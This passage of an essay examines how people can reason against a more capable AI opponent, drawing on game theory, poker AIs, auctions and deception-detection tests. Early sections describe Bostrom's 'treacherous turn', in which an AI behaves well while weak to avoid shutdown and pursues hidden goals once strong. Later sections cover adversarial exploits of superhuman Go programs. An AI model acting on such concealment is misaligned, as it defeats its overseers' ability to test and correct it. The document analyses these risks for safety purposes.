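The argument holds even when people don't look down on their opponents. Someone who predicts by simulating, like Daniel in the 11–20 game, can nest only a limited number of models, however highly he thinks of the other player.

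A superior opponent can also choose what evidence people get to see. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a case in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his story, AI systems spread through transport, industry and the armed forces. The early ones cause accidents and the smarter ones cause fewer, so people conclude from sound data that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a research group tests a much more general system in a closed environment. Its behavior improves as its intelligence increases, so the researchers release it.

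Bostrom calls it a treacherous turn when a system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough. *Treacherous Turn*, a short entry on a website for AI safety research, gives some reasons a system might do this. A weak agent gains more by trading with others than by trying to take what it wants, and it can't yet stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals.

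Tests of behaviour can't expose a system like this, because a system that is waiting also behaves well. Suppose the researchers consider three types of system. One shares their goals and passes every test, one is faulty and passes each test half the time, and one is waiting and passes every test. Bayesian updating then gives:

| Type of system | Probability before testing | Probability after ten passed tests |
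|---|---|---|
| Shares the researchers' goals | 60% | 86% |
| Faulty | 30% | 0.04% |
| Waiting until it is strong enough | 10% | 14% |

The researchers are right to be more confident that the system works. But the probability that the system is waiting has also risen, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would leave that probability at 14%.

Bostrom also describes stranger versions. An AI might accept being shut down if it expected its builders to give the next system similar goals, and it might malfunction in a way that taught the engineers a false lesson. An AI might also have no plan at first. If its goal were to make its sponsor happy, it could do so in the intended way until it became clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Bostrom thinks it would be "hubristic" to suppose that people could anticipate everything that might influence such a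 system.

His story shows that this could happen, but not that it is likely. For it to happen, the system must have goals that conflict with people's and hide them without making a mistake, and the researchers must have only its behaviour to go on. A system just beginning to be able to deceive would presumably try it clumsily at some point and get caught.

The basic version of the story also requires very little depth of modelling. Researchers who expect the system to keep behaving as it has are reasoning at depth 0, and depth 1 is enough to exploit them. Anybody who has read Bostrom can follow the plan. The researchers in the table had the waiting system on their list and still couldn't identify it, because it behaved exactly as a friendly system would. The story is therefore a strong reason to distrust good behaviour as evidence, but it doesn't depend on an AI whose reasoning people can't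 follow.

### Predicting by watching

The argument's opening claim is too strong about how people treat opponents. Many people change their play when they hear that an opponent is strong, and in 2024 students overestimated the reasoning of two chatbots.

In most of these experiments, people also chose once and saw no results until the end, so they had to rely almost entirely on their own reasoning. People who deal with the same AI system for months can watch what it does. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, mention that programs beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but that people learned to beat the programs with more experience against them.

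But in Bostrom's story, the move that matters comes only once, after many misleading ones. The single-shot experiments therefore model that move fairly well, though they are a poor model of someone's daily dealings with an AI system.

### Winning at poker without modelling the players

An AI system can also be superior without reasoning through more layers about its opponent. Two poker programs that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University are clear examples. Both play no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players bet over four rounds on partly hidden cards, and a player with a poor hand can win by betting so much that the others give up.

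In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe how their program Libratus played two-player no-limit poker against four leading professionals in January 2017. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it won an average of $14.70 per hand, or 0.147 times the $100 big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets that open a hand). It also beat each of the four individually.

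Libratus did this without working out what the professionals were thinking. Before the match, it played a simplified form of the game against itself. It kept a running total of how much better it would have done by taking each possible action, and chose actions with high totals more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy from this process approaches a Nash equilibrium. If the rules of such a game favour neither side, a player using an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

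In rock–paper–scissors, that only guarantees a tie. Suppose we add a fourth option, string, which beats paper but loses to rock and scissors. Ruth chooses rock, paper or scissors at random, each a third of the time, and never string. When her opponent picks string, he loses two times out of three and wins once. If he picks it in one round out of ten, he loses a thirtieth of the stake per round on average. He loses because of his own mistakes, even if he knows exactly how she chooses and she knows nothing about him, and poker offers far more opportunities for mistakes.

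Libratus only approximated an equilibrium. In smaller games, Brown and Sandholm measured the shortfall as exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses against its strongest possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Largely to keep exploitability low, they did not have Libratus look for the professionals' weaknesses, because a program that departs from balanced play to exploit an opponent's habit can be exploited in return.

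In the later rounds of a hand, Libratus recalculated its strategy in more detail, usually with a method meant to keep the opponent from gaining by the change, whatever he did. Some earlier programs had assumed that the opponent would play according to the program's own plan. When Brown and Sandholm tried this approach in smaller games, it lowered exploitability in one case and raised it almost tenfold in another.

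Libratus did use the professionals' play in one way, to find gaps in its strategy. Each night it checked how well its plan covered the bet sizes they had used most, and calculated better responses to some of those it handled worst.

Brown and Sandholm's second program, Pluribus, played six-player poker. It played 10,000 hands against thirteen professionals, five at a time, and won 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025, which is a high rate in this form of poker. Pluribus did not learn from human games or adapt to its opponents. It allowed for opponents who might fold, call or raise more than its own strategy would, but this was not based on studying people. Computing its basic strategy took eight days and would have cost about $144 on rented machines.

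Darren Elias, one of two professionals who each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, told the news agency AFP in *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019) that the program's main strength was mixing its strategies. He said people try to do this too, but most can't do it in a perfectly random way and keep it up. So he understood what the program was doing and why, but couldn't do it himself.

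The programs didn't need to know their human opponent's level of reasoning. They arguably did move up through levels of reasoning in self-play, since each learned to beat earlier versions of itself, but they did so before the match and only against themselves.

An equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee outside two-player games with strictly opposed interests. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to be evenly spaced, and players who each calculate one on their own will probably not choose the same one. An AI system also gains in a negotiation from a good estimate of the other side's limit, so its ability to model people matters more there than in poker.

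### Knowing who will win

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a character much cleverer than herself would do. According to *Vinge's Principle*, which the online reference work Arbital named after him, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a game too complicated for perfect play. If you could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself.

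The principle concerns what people can do unaided in the time they have. Someone with the program's code and several lifetimes could work out its next move on paper. The principle also doesn't apply to very simple games, such as the two-player guessing game, where anyone who understands the game knows that a perfect opponent will choose 0. In chess and anything harder, though, it is almost true by definition that people mispredict a superior opponent's moves.

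People who can't predict a superior AI's moves may still foresee their defeat. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov plays better chess than some ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. He is too weak a player to tell the two apart, and would guess the same next move for either. But if they play each other, he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving her to the airport can't predict the turns, but she knows where the car will end up.

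Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines its title term as being unsure of an agent's actions but confident of their result, and illustrates it with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, it probably saw something you missed, and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

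So the final step of the argument fails when people know an opponent's aim and strength. Nobody is surprised to lose to a good chess program, and a player can refuse to bet on the game. But Yudkowsky's forecast depends on knowing what Kasparov wants, and the passenger has to know that her friend wants her to catch the flight. Bostrom's researchers are wrong about what their system wants. Arbital suggests that if an agent's past actions have had a consistent result, we might infer that this result is its goal and expect more of the same. The researchers do this, but the system has produced results that lead them to infer the wrong goal.

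Some losses also go unnoticed, as in Anthropic's market. Unlike a poker player, who can see how much she has lost, a seller rarely finds out what the buyer would have paid.

### What a wrong prediction costs

A player can mispredict her opponent and lose nothing. The students who expected ChatGPT and Claude to choose low numbers were badly wrong but would have won the prize anyway. Ruth's opponent, however, predicts her as well as anyone could and still loses. His loss depends on how good his own choices are, and better predictions help only when the opponent's play can be exploited.

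Even a very strong AI player may have exploitable weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to play against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Their programs didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo at full strength by luring it into serious blunders. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) notes that wins of this kind set a lower bound on a program's exploitability, so KataGo's worst-case play is far from perfect, however well it plays on average.

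The human experts only needed to learn a trick that worked, not to follow KataGo's reasoning. But they had help finding it, because Wang and colleagues could train their programs against an unchanging KataGo and lose without penalty. A company selling itself to a buyer with a superior AI adviser gets one attempt. It can't practice first, and neither can a government in a crisis.

### A mere tool, or a mastermind

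People can also make mistakes that have little to do with levels of reasoning, such as treating an AI system as a tool with no strategy. Suppose Martin sends an AI agent to buy Rosa's van, and the agent asks her for the lowest price she would take. If she types "€6,000", as she would fill in a box on a form, Martin's best offer drops from €7,000 to €6,100 and her gain falls from €1,000 to €100. Some of the AI buyers that told sellers their budgets made the same mistake. Rosa has failed to think of the agent as a player, which is different from crediting it with one step too few. She would probably never have told a human buyer her lowest price.

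In Bostrom's story, the belief that smarter AI is safer AI has a similar flaw. A car's navigation system doesn't respond to its owner's expectations, so its safety record is a good guide to its future behavior. The same record is much weaker evidence about a system that takes its observers into account. Treating AI as a tool is often correct, and it fits Pluribus, which played a fixed strategy regardless of its opponents. The professionals would have lost just as much to Pluribus if they had thought of it as a calculator.

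The opposite error is to overestimate an AI system's cunning and give up unnecessarily. A poker player who folded every hand against Pluribus in a six-player game would pay one big blind and one small blind, which is half as much, every six hands, or about 0.25 big blinds per hand. Elias lost 0.040 per hand against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, the other professional who faced five copies, lost 0.025, and Brown and Sandholm mention that he tended to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations. A little caution may have helped him, although each man played only 5,000 hands, so the difference between them could easily be luck. Folding every hand would have cost him ten times what he lost.

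Strange moves are especially likely to mislead someone who overestimates an AI system, because an odd move may simply be a mistake, as KataGo's blunders were. Arbital's advice to fear a surprising move is sound against Deep Blue, whose strength is beyond doubt. Suppose that a strong system makes a particular odd-looking move once in a hundred games, and a weak one makes it once in five. Someone who was 99.9% sure that the system was strong should still be 98% sure after seeing the move. Someone who was only 80% sure should now think there is a 17% chance that it is strong.

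Alon and colleagues raise the same concern about their defence, in which an agent stops cooperating with an opponent it can't explain. The agent may give up short-term gains by quitting. In people, a detector of this kind can also become too sensitive, so that they see deception where there is none. Alon and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for conspiratorial thinking. An opponent that reasons more deeply can take the detector into account too, though the threat of quitting still limits what it can get away with.

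### How far the student results stretch

Students in the laboratory typically misjudged one another by a step or two. The games limit the harm from a much larger error, since the most a student can lose to a deeper opponent is the bonus in the 11–20 game or her chance of the prize in the guessing game. In de Weerd and colleagues' simulations, the advantage of an extra layer had almost disappeared by the fourth layer. Extrapolating depth alone would suggest that a superior reasoner gains rather little.

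That conclusion would also be wrong, because economists designed these games so that calculation, memory and knowledge of the subject would hardly matter, and those are the areas where an AI system may be furthest ahead. Libratus was not ten steps deeper than the professional poker players in any sense that a level-k researcher could measure. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into other organisations' computer systems, but those incidents don't measure depth of reasoning either.

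The habit behind the students' errors may carry over to AI opponents better than the size of the errors does. A student who assumes that others think roughly as she does is usually nearly right, because they are students too. The same assumption about an AI system could be slightly wrong or very wrong, and she has no experience that would help her tell which. The bargaining experiments with GPT-5 come closer to the case of people facing a more capable AI. But where the model did better than trained students, the results don't show whether it was thinking further ahead or just bargaining better.

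## Ways to act well without predicting the opponent

Some choices work out tolerably well whatever the opponent is thinking, so a player can make them without knowing how far ahead her opponent reasons, but she usually earns less than she would with a correct prediction.

### Playing for the best worst case

A maximin strategy is the choice whose worst possible result is the least bad. It works best in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, Ida and her opponent each show heads or tails. She wins a penny from him if the coins match and loses one to him if they differ.

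Suppose Ida shows heads with probability p. If p is above one half, an opponent who knows this can show tails every time and win 2p − 1 pennies per round on average. If p is below one half, he can show heads and win 1 − 2p. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (2015) uses this argument to show that her expected loss is smallest at p = 1/2, where it is zero.

*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes a program designed to win this game by predicting people's choices. It also points out that the game ends in a draw on average if either player picks heads or tails at random with equal probability. So Ida could hold this program, or a far better one, to a draw on average by tossing a coin it can't see and playing the result.

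But she would also draw with a weak opponent. The table shows her average winnings in pennies over 100 rounds:

| Ida's strategy | Against someone who shows heads 70% of the time | Against someone who knows her odds and exploits them |
|---|---|---|
| Heads half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Heads 60% of the time | +8 | −20 |
| Always heads | +40 | −100 |

Outside zero-sum games, maximin can give up only a little payoff, provide no guidance or be risky. In the 11–20 game, it means asking for 20 shekels, which guarantees a payoff of 20. Against the Tel Aviv students, this would have earned three shekels less on average than the best request. In a guessing game with three or more players, maximin doesn't help a player choose because every number can lose.

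In *Security under Uncertainty*, people acting as defenders in a security game did better against attackers who chose at random than against attackers who adapted. They also learned to exploit an attacker who followed a cautious minimax strategy with fixed odds. Maximin limits a player's own losses, but when the two sides' payoffs aren't exact opposites, it doesn't limit what the opponent can gain from knowing the player's odds.

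People randomise less reliably without a coin. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes people as poor at behaving randomly. But in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, people who played rock–paper–scissors against an unexploitable computer played almost randomly as a group, with a slight preference for rock.

Whether people mix their choices may depend on who they think they are playing. In an experiment in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, the opponent played straightforwardly at first and then became deceptive. After the change, people who faced a human mixed their choices, while people who faced a robot or a laptop tried to exploit the new pattern. Those facing machines won more often because the pattern was real. Trying to exploit it would have hurt them against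 a machine that changed its pattern once people relied on it.

### Rules that make honesty the best choice

The rules of a game can sometimes remove the need to guess what opponents will do. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. A lower bid leaves her a larger profit if she wins but makes winning less likely, so the right bid depends on her rivals' bids. In the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. The economist John Kagel notes that Vickrey designed it specifically to remove this uncertainty about rivals' bids.

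Suppose a painting is worth €500 to Maya. The table shows her gain in euros from three possible bids:

| Highest rival bid | She bids €450 | She bids €500 | She bids €650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| €480 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| €600 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| €700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding what the painting is worth to Maya is weakly dominant for her. A rival with a perfect model of her can outbid her, but he can't make her pay more than €500.

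This protection depends on whoever runs the auction. If the seller can see Maya's bid, he can add a false one of €499, and her gain in the first row falls from €100 to €1. She then pays roughly what she bids, as in an ordinary auction, and has to guess the other bids again. She also needs to know what the painting is worth to her. If the seller convinces her that it is worth €700, her honest bid will be €700. Someone facing a stronger opponent also often has no say in the rules.

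Many experiments have found that people often miss the best strategy in second-price auctions. In one that Kagel and Dan Levin published in 1993, 62% of bids were above the bidder's value, 30% were about equal to it and 8% were below. *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules* reports that overbidding persists even among experienced bidders.

Bidders do much better in an English auction, where the price rises in the open until one bidder is left, than in a second-price auction. The best strategy in both is to bid one's own value, which in an English auction means staying in until the price reaches it. This is presumably easier to see in an English auction, because a bidder who stays in too long watches the price pass what the item is worth to her. People who had bid in an English auction also came closer to the best strategy in later second-price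 auctions.

### A limit fixed in advance

Most negotiations have no such rules, but a negotiator can set one for herself by choosing a limit before the talks begin. Martin, who can buy an equally good van elsewhere for €9,000, might write that figure down and refuse to pay more, whatever the seller tells him.

Suppose the seller says her van has a new engine, which would make it worth €10,000 to Martin, and asks for €9,500. His limit costs him a €500 gain if the claim is true and saves him from overpaying by €500 if it is false. If he is good at telling true claims from false ones, he does better without the limit. But if the seller can make false claims as convincing as true ones, his being convinced is no evidence that the claim is true. He can recover some of the lost deals by raising the limit only on evidence he has checked without the seller, such as a mechanic's report.

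A limit of €9,000 prevents a loss but doesn't guarantee a gain. Imagine a seller so skilled that she gets Martin to pay his full limit whenever that is more than her own. If her limit is equally likely to be anywhere from €5,000 to €8,000, a stricter limit can serve him better:

| Martin's limit | Chance of a deal | His gain from a deal | His average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| €9,000 | 100% | €0 | €0 |
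| €8,000 | 100% | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| €7,000 | 67% | €2,000 | €1,333 |
| €6,000 | 33% | €3,000 | €1,000 |

With a limit of €7,000, one negotiation in three fails even though both sides could have gained from a deal. Martin still needs a rough idea of what sellers will accept, but he doesn't need to know how this seller thinks.

People often set limits like this, and anyone who sends an AI agent to bargain for them has to state one. It is still unclear how well a limit protects people from a stronger bargainer. The experiments that matched people with Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-5 did not compare people who had committed to a limit with people who hadn't.

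### Noticing that no model fits

The receiver in the ultimatum game, which a deeper sender fooled by posing as random, never asked whether any sender on its list was believable. In the journal version of their work, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, add this missing question as two tests, which the receiver runs in every round for each type of sender on its list:

- **Typical behaviour.** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each with gzip, a program for shrinking computer files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. If the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, the type fails.
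- **Expected reward.** The receiver simulates what it would have earned from that type so far. If its actual total is unusually low or high, the type fails.

Over twelve rounds, a random sender pays an average of 6 units to a receiver that accepts every offer, and the total is between 4.6 and 7.4 about 80% of the time. A sender that offers half a unit first and a tenth of a unit in each later round pays 1.6, which is below that range, so it doesn't count as random by this standard.

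A type that fails either test stays off the list for the rest of the game. When the list is empty, the receiver stops modeling its opponent and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every offer from then on. Refusing costs the receiver money too, but it leaves the sender with nothing. The threat works because the sender's extra depth, which made the deception possible, also lets it model the receiver accurately and foresee the refusals.

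In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the deeper sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and pay more. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. A sender that insisted on keeping half of the money took part only when the tests were lenient.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean the receiver earns more. With some settings, it earned about as much as it did without the tests. Other settings cut its earnings by more than half because it refused in so many rounds. Alon and colleagues describe the result as fairer but potentially less lucrative.

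Their other game is zero-sum. One of two payoff tables applies for all twelve rounds. The row player knows which one, the column player doesn't, and neither sees any winnings until the end. This is the first table, showing what the row player wins from the column player:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

In the second table, Left gives the row player 0, Middle gives 4, and the two numbers under Right are swapped. A simple row player who expects random columns prefers Top in the first table and Bottom in the second, so a column player of depth 0 can infer the table and choose the column that gives the row player 0. A row player of depth 1 exploits this by opening with Bottom when the first table applies. The depth-0 column player then wrongly infers the second table, chooses Left and loses 4. A column player of depth 2 recognizes the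 deception and chooses Right, where the row player loses 2 by playing Bottom.

The row player, which has depth 1, is now the victim. It can't check its winnings, but the test of typical behaviour shows that the column player's choices don't fit what it expects, so it falls back on maximin. The worst result is 0 for Top and −2 for Bottom, so it plays Top. The column player's best reply is Middle, and both players get 0.

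### False alarms and opponents who adapt

The tests can also reject an opponent who isn't deceiving anyone. In the settings Alon and colleagues illustrate, a type passes the reward test only if the receiver's total is between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. More than half of truly random senders would therefore fail in any given round, and a type that fails once is never reconsidered. In simulations with strict settings, the receiver ended up refusing a random sender's money, which achieved nothing because a random sender doesn't react to refusals.

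Even a more accurate alarm would often be wrong if deception is rare. Suppose 10 senders in 100 are deceivers, and the alarm catches 9 of them but also goes off for 18 of the 90 honest ones. Two thirds of the alarms would then be false. The right response to an alarm depends on how much is lost by refusing, and permanent refusal gives up a lot over what may be an honest mistake. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well the behaviour fits, so that the response could be milder in doubtful cases.

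The opposite problem is an opponent who learns to stay just under the threshold. Alon and colleagues assume that the deceptive sender knows exactly how the tests work, and the sender did adapt its offers to pass them. But if the receiver accepts any total within the middle 80%, the sender has to leave the receiver about 4.6 units over twelve rounds instead of 1.6. The threshold therefore works somewhat like Martin's limit, capping what a cleverer opponent can take even when the opponent knows about it.

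The cap gets weaker near the end of the game, when the receiver has few offers left to refuse. It also gives little protection when a single move matters more than all the earlier ones together, as in Bostrom's story.

Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar check on the output of language models might help detect attempts to manipulate users. They tested the method only on simulated agents, so its value for people is unknown. One inspiration for the method was a model of a repeated trust game in which an irritated player stops cooperating altogether. People who reject insulting offers in the ultimatum game do something similar without calculation.

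The reward test is the easier of the two for a person to run, since she only has to compare what she got with what she expected. But she needs a sound expectation first, and someone whose agent sells a single item in a market like Anthropic's may not have one.
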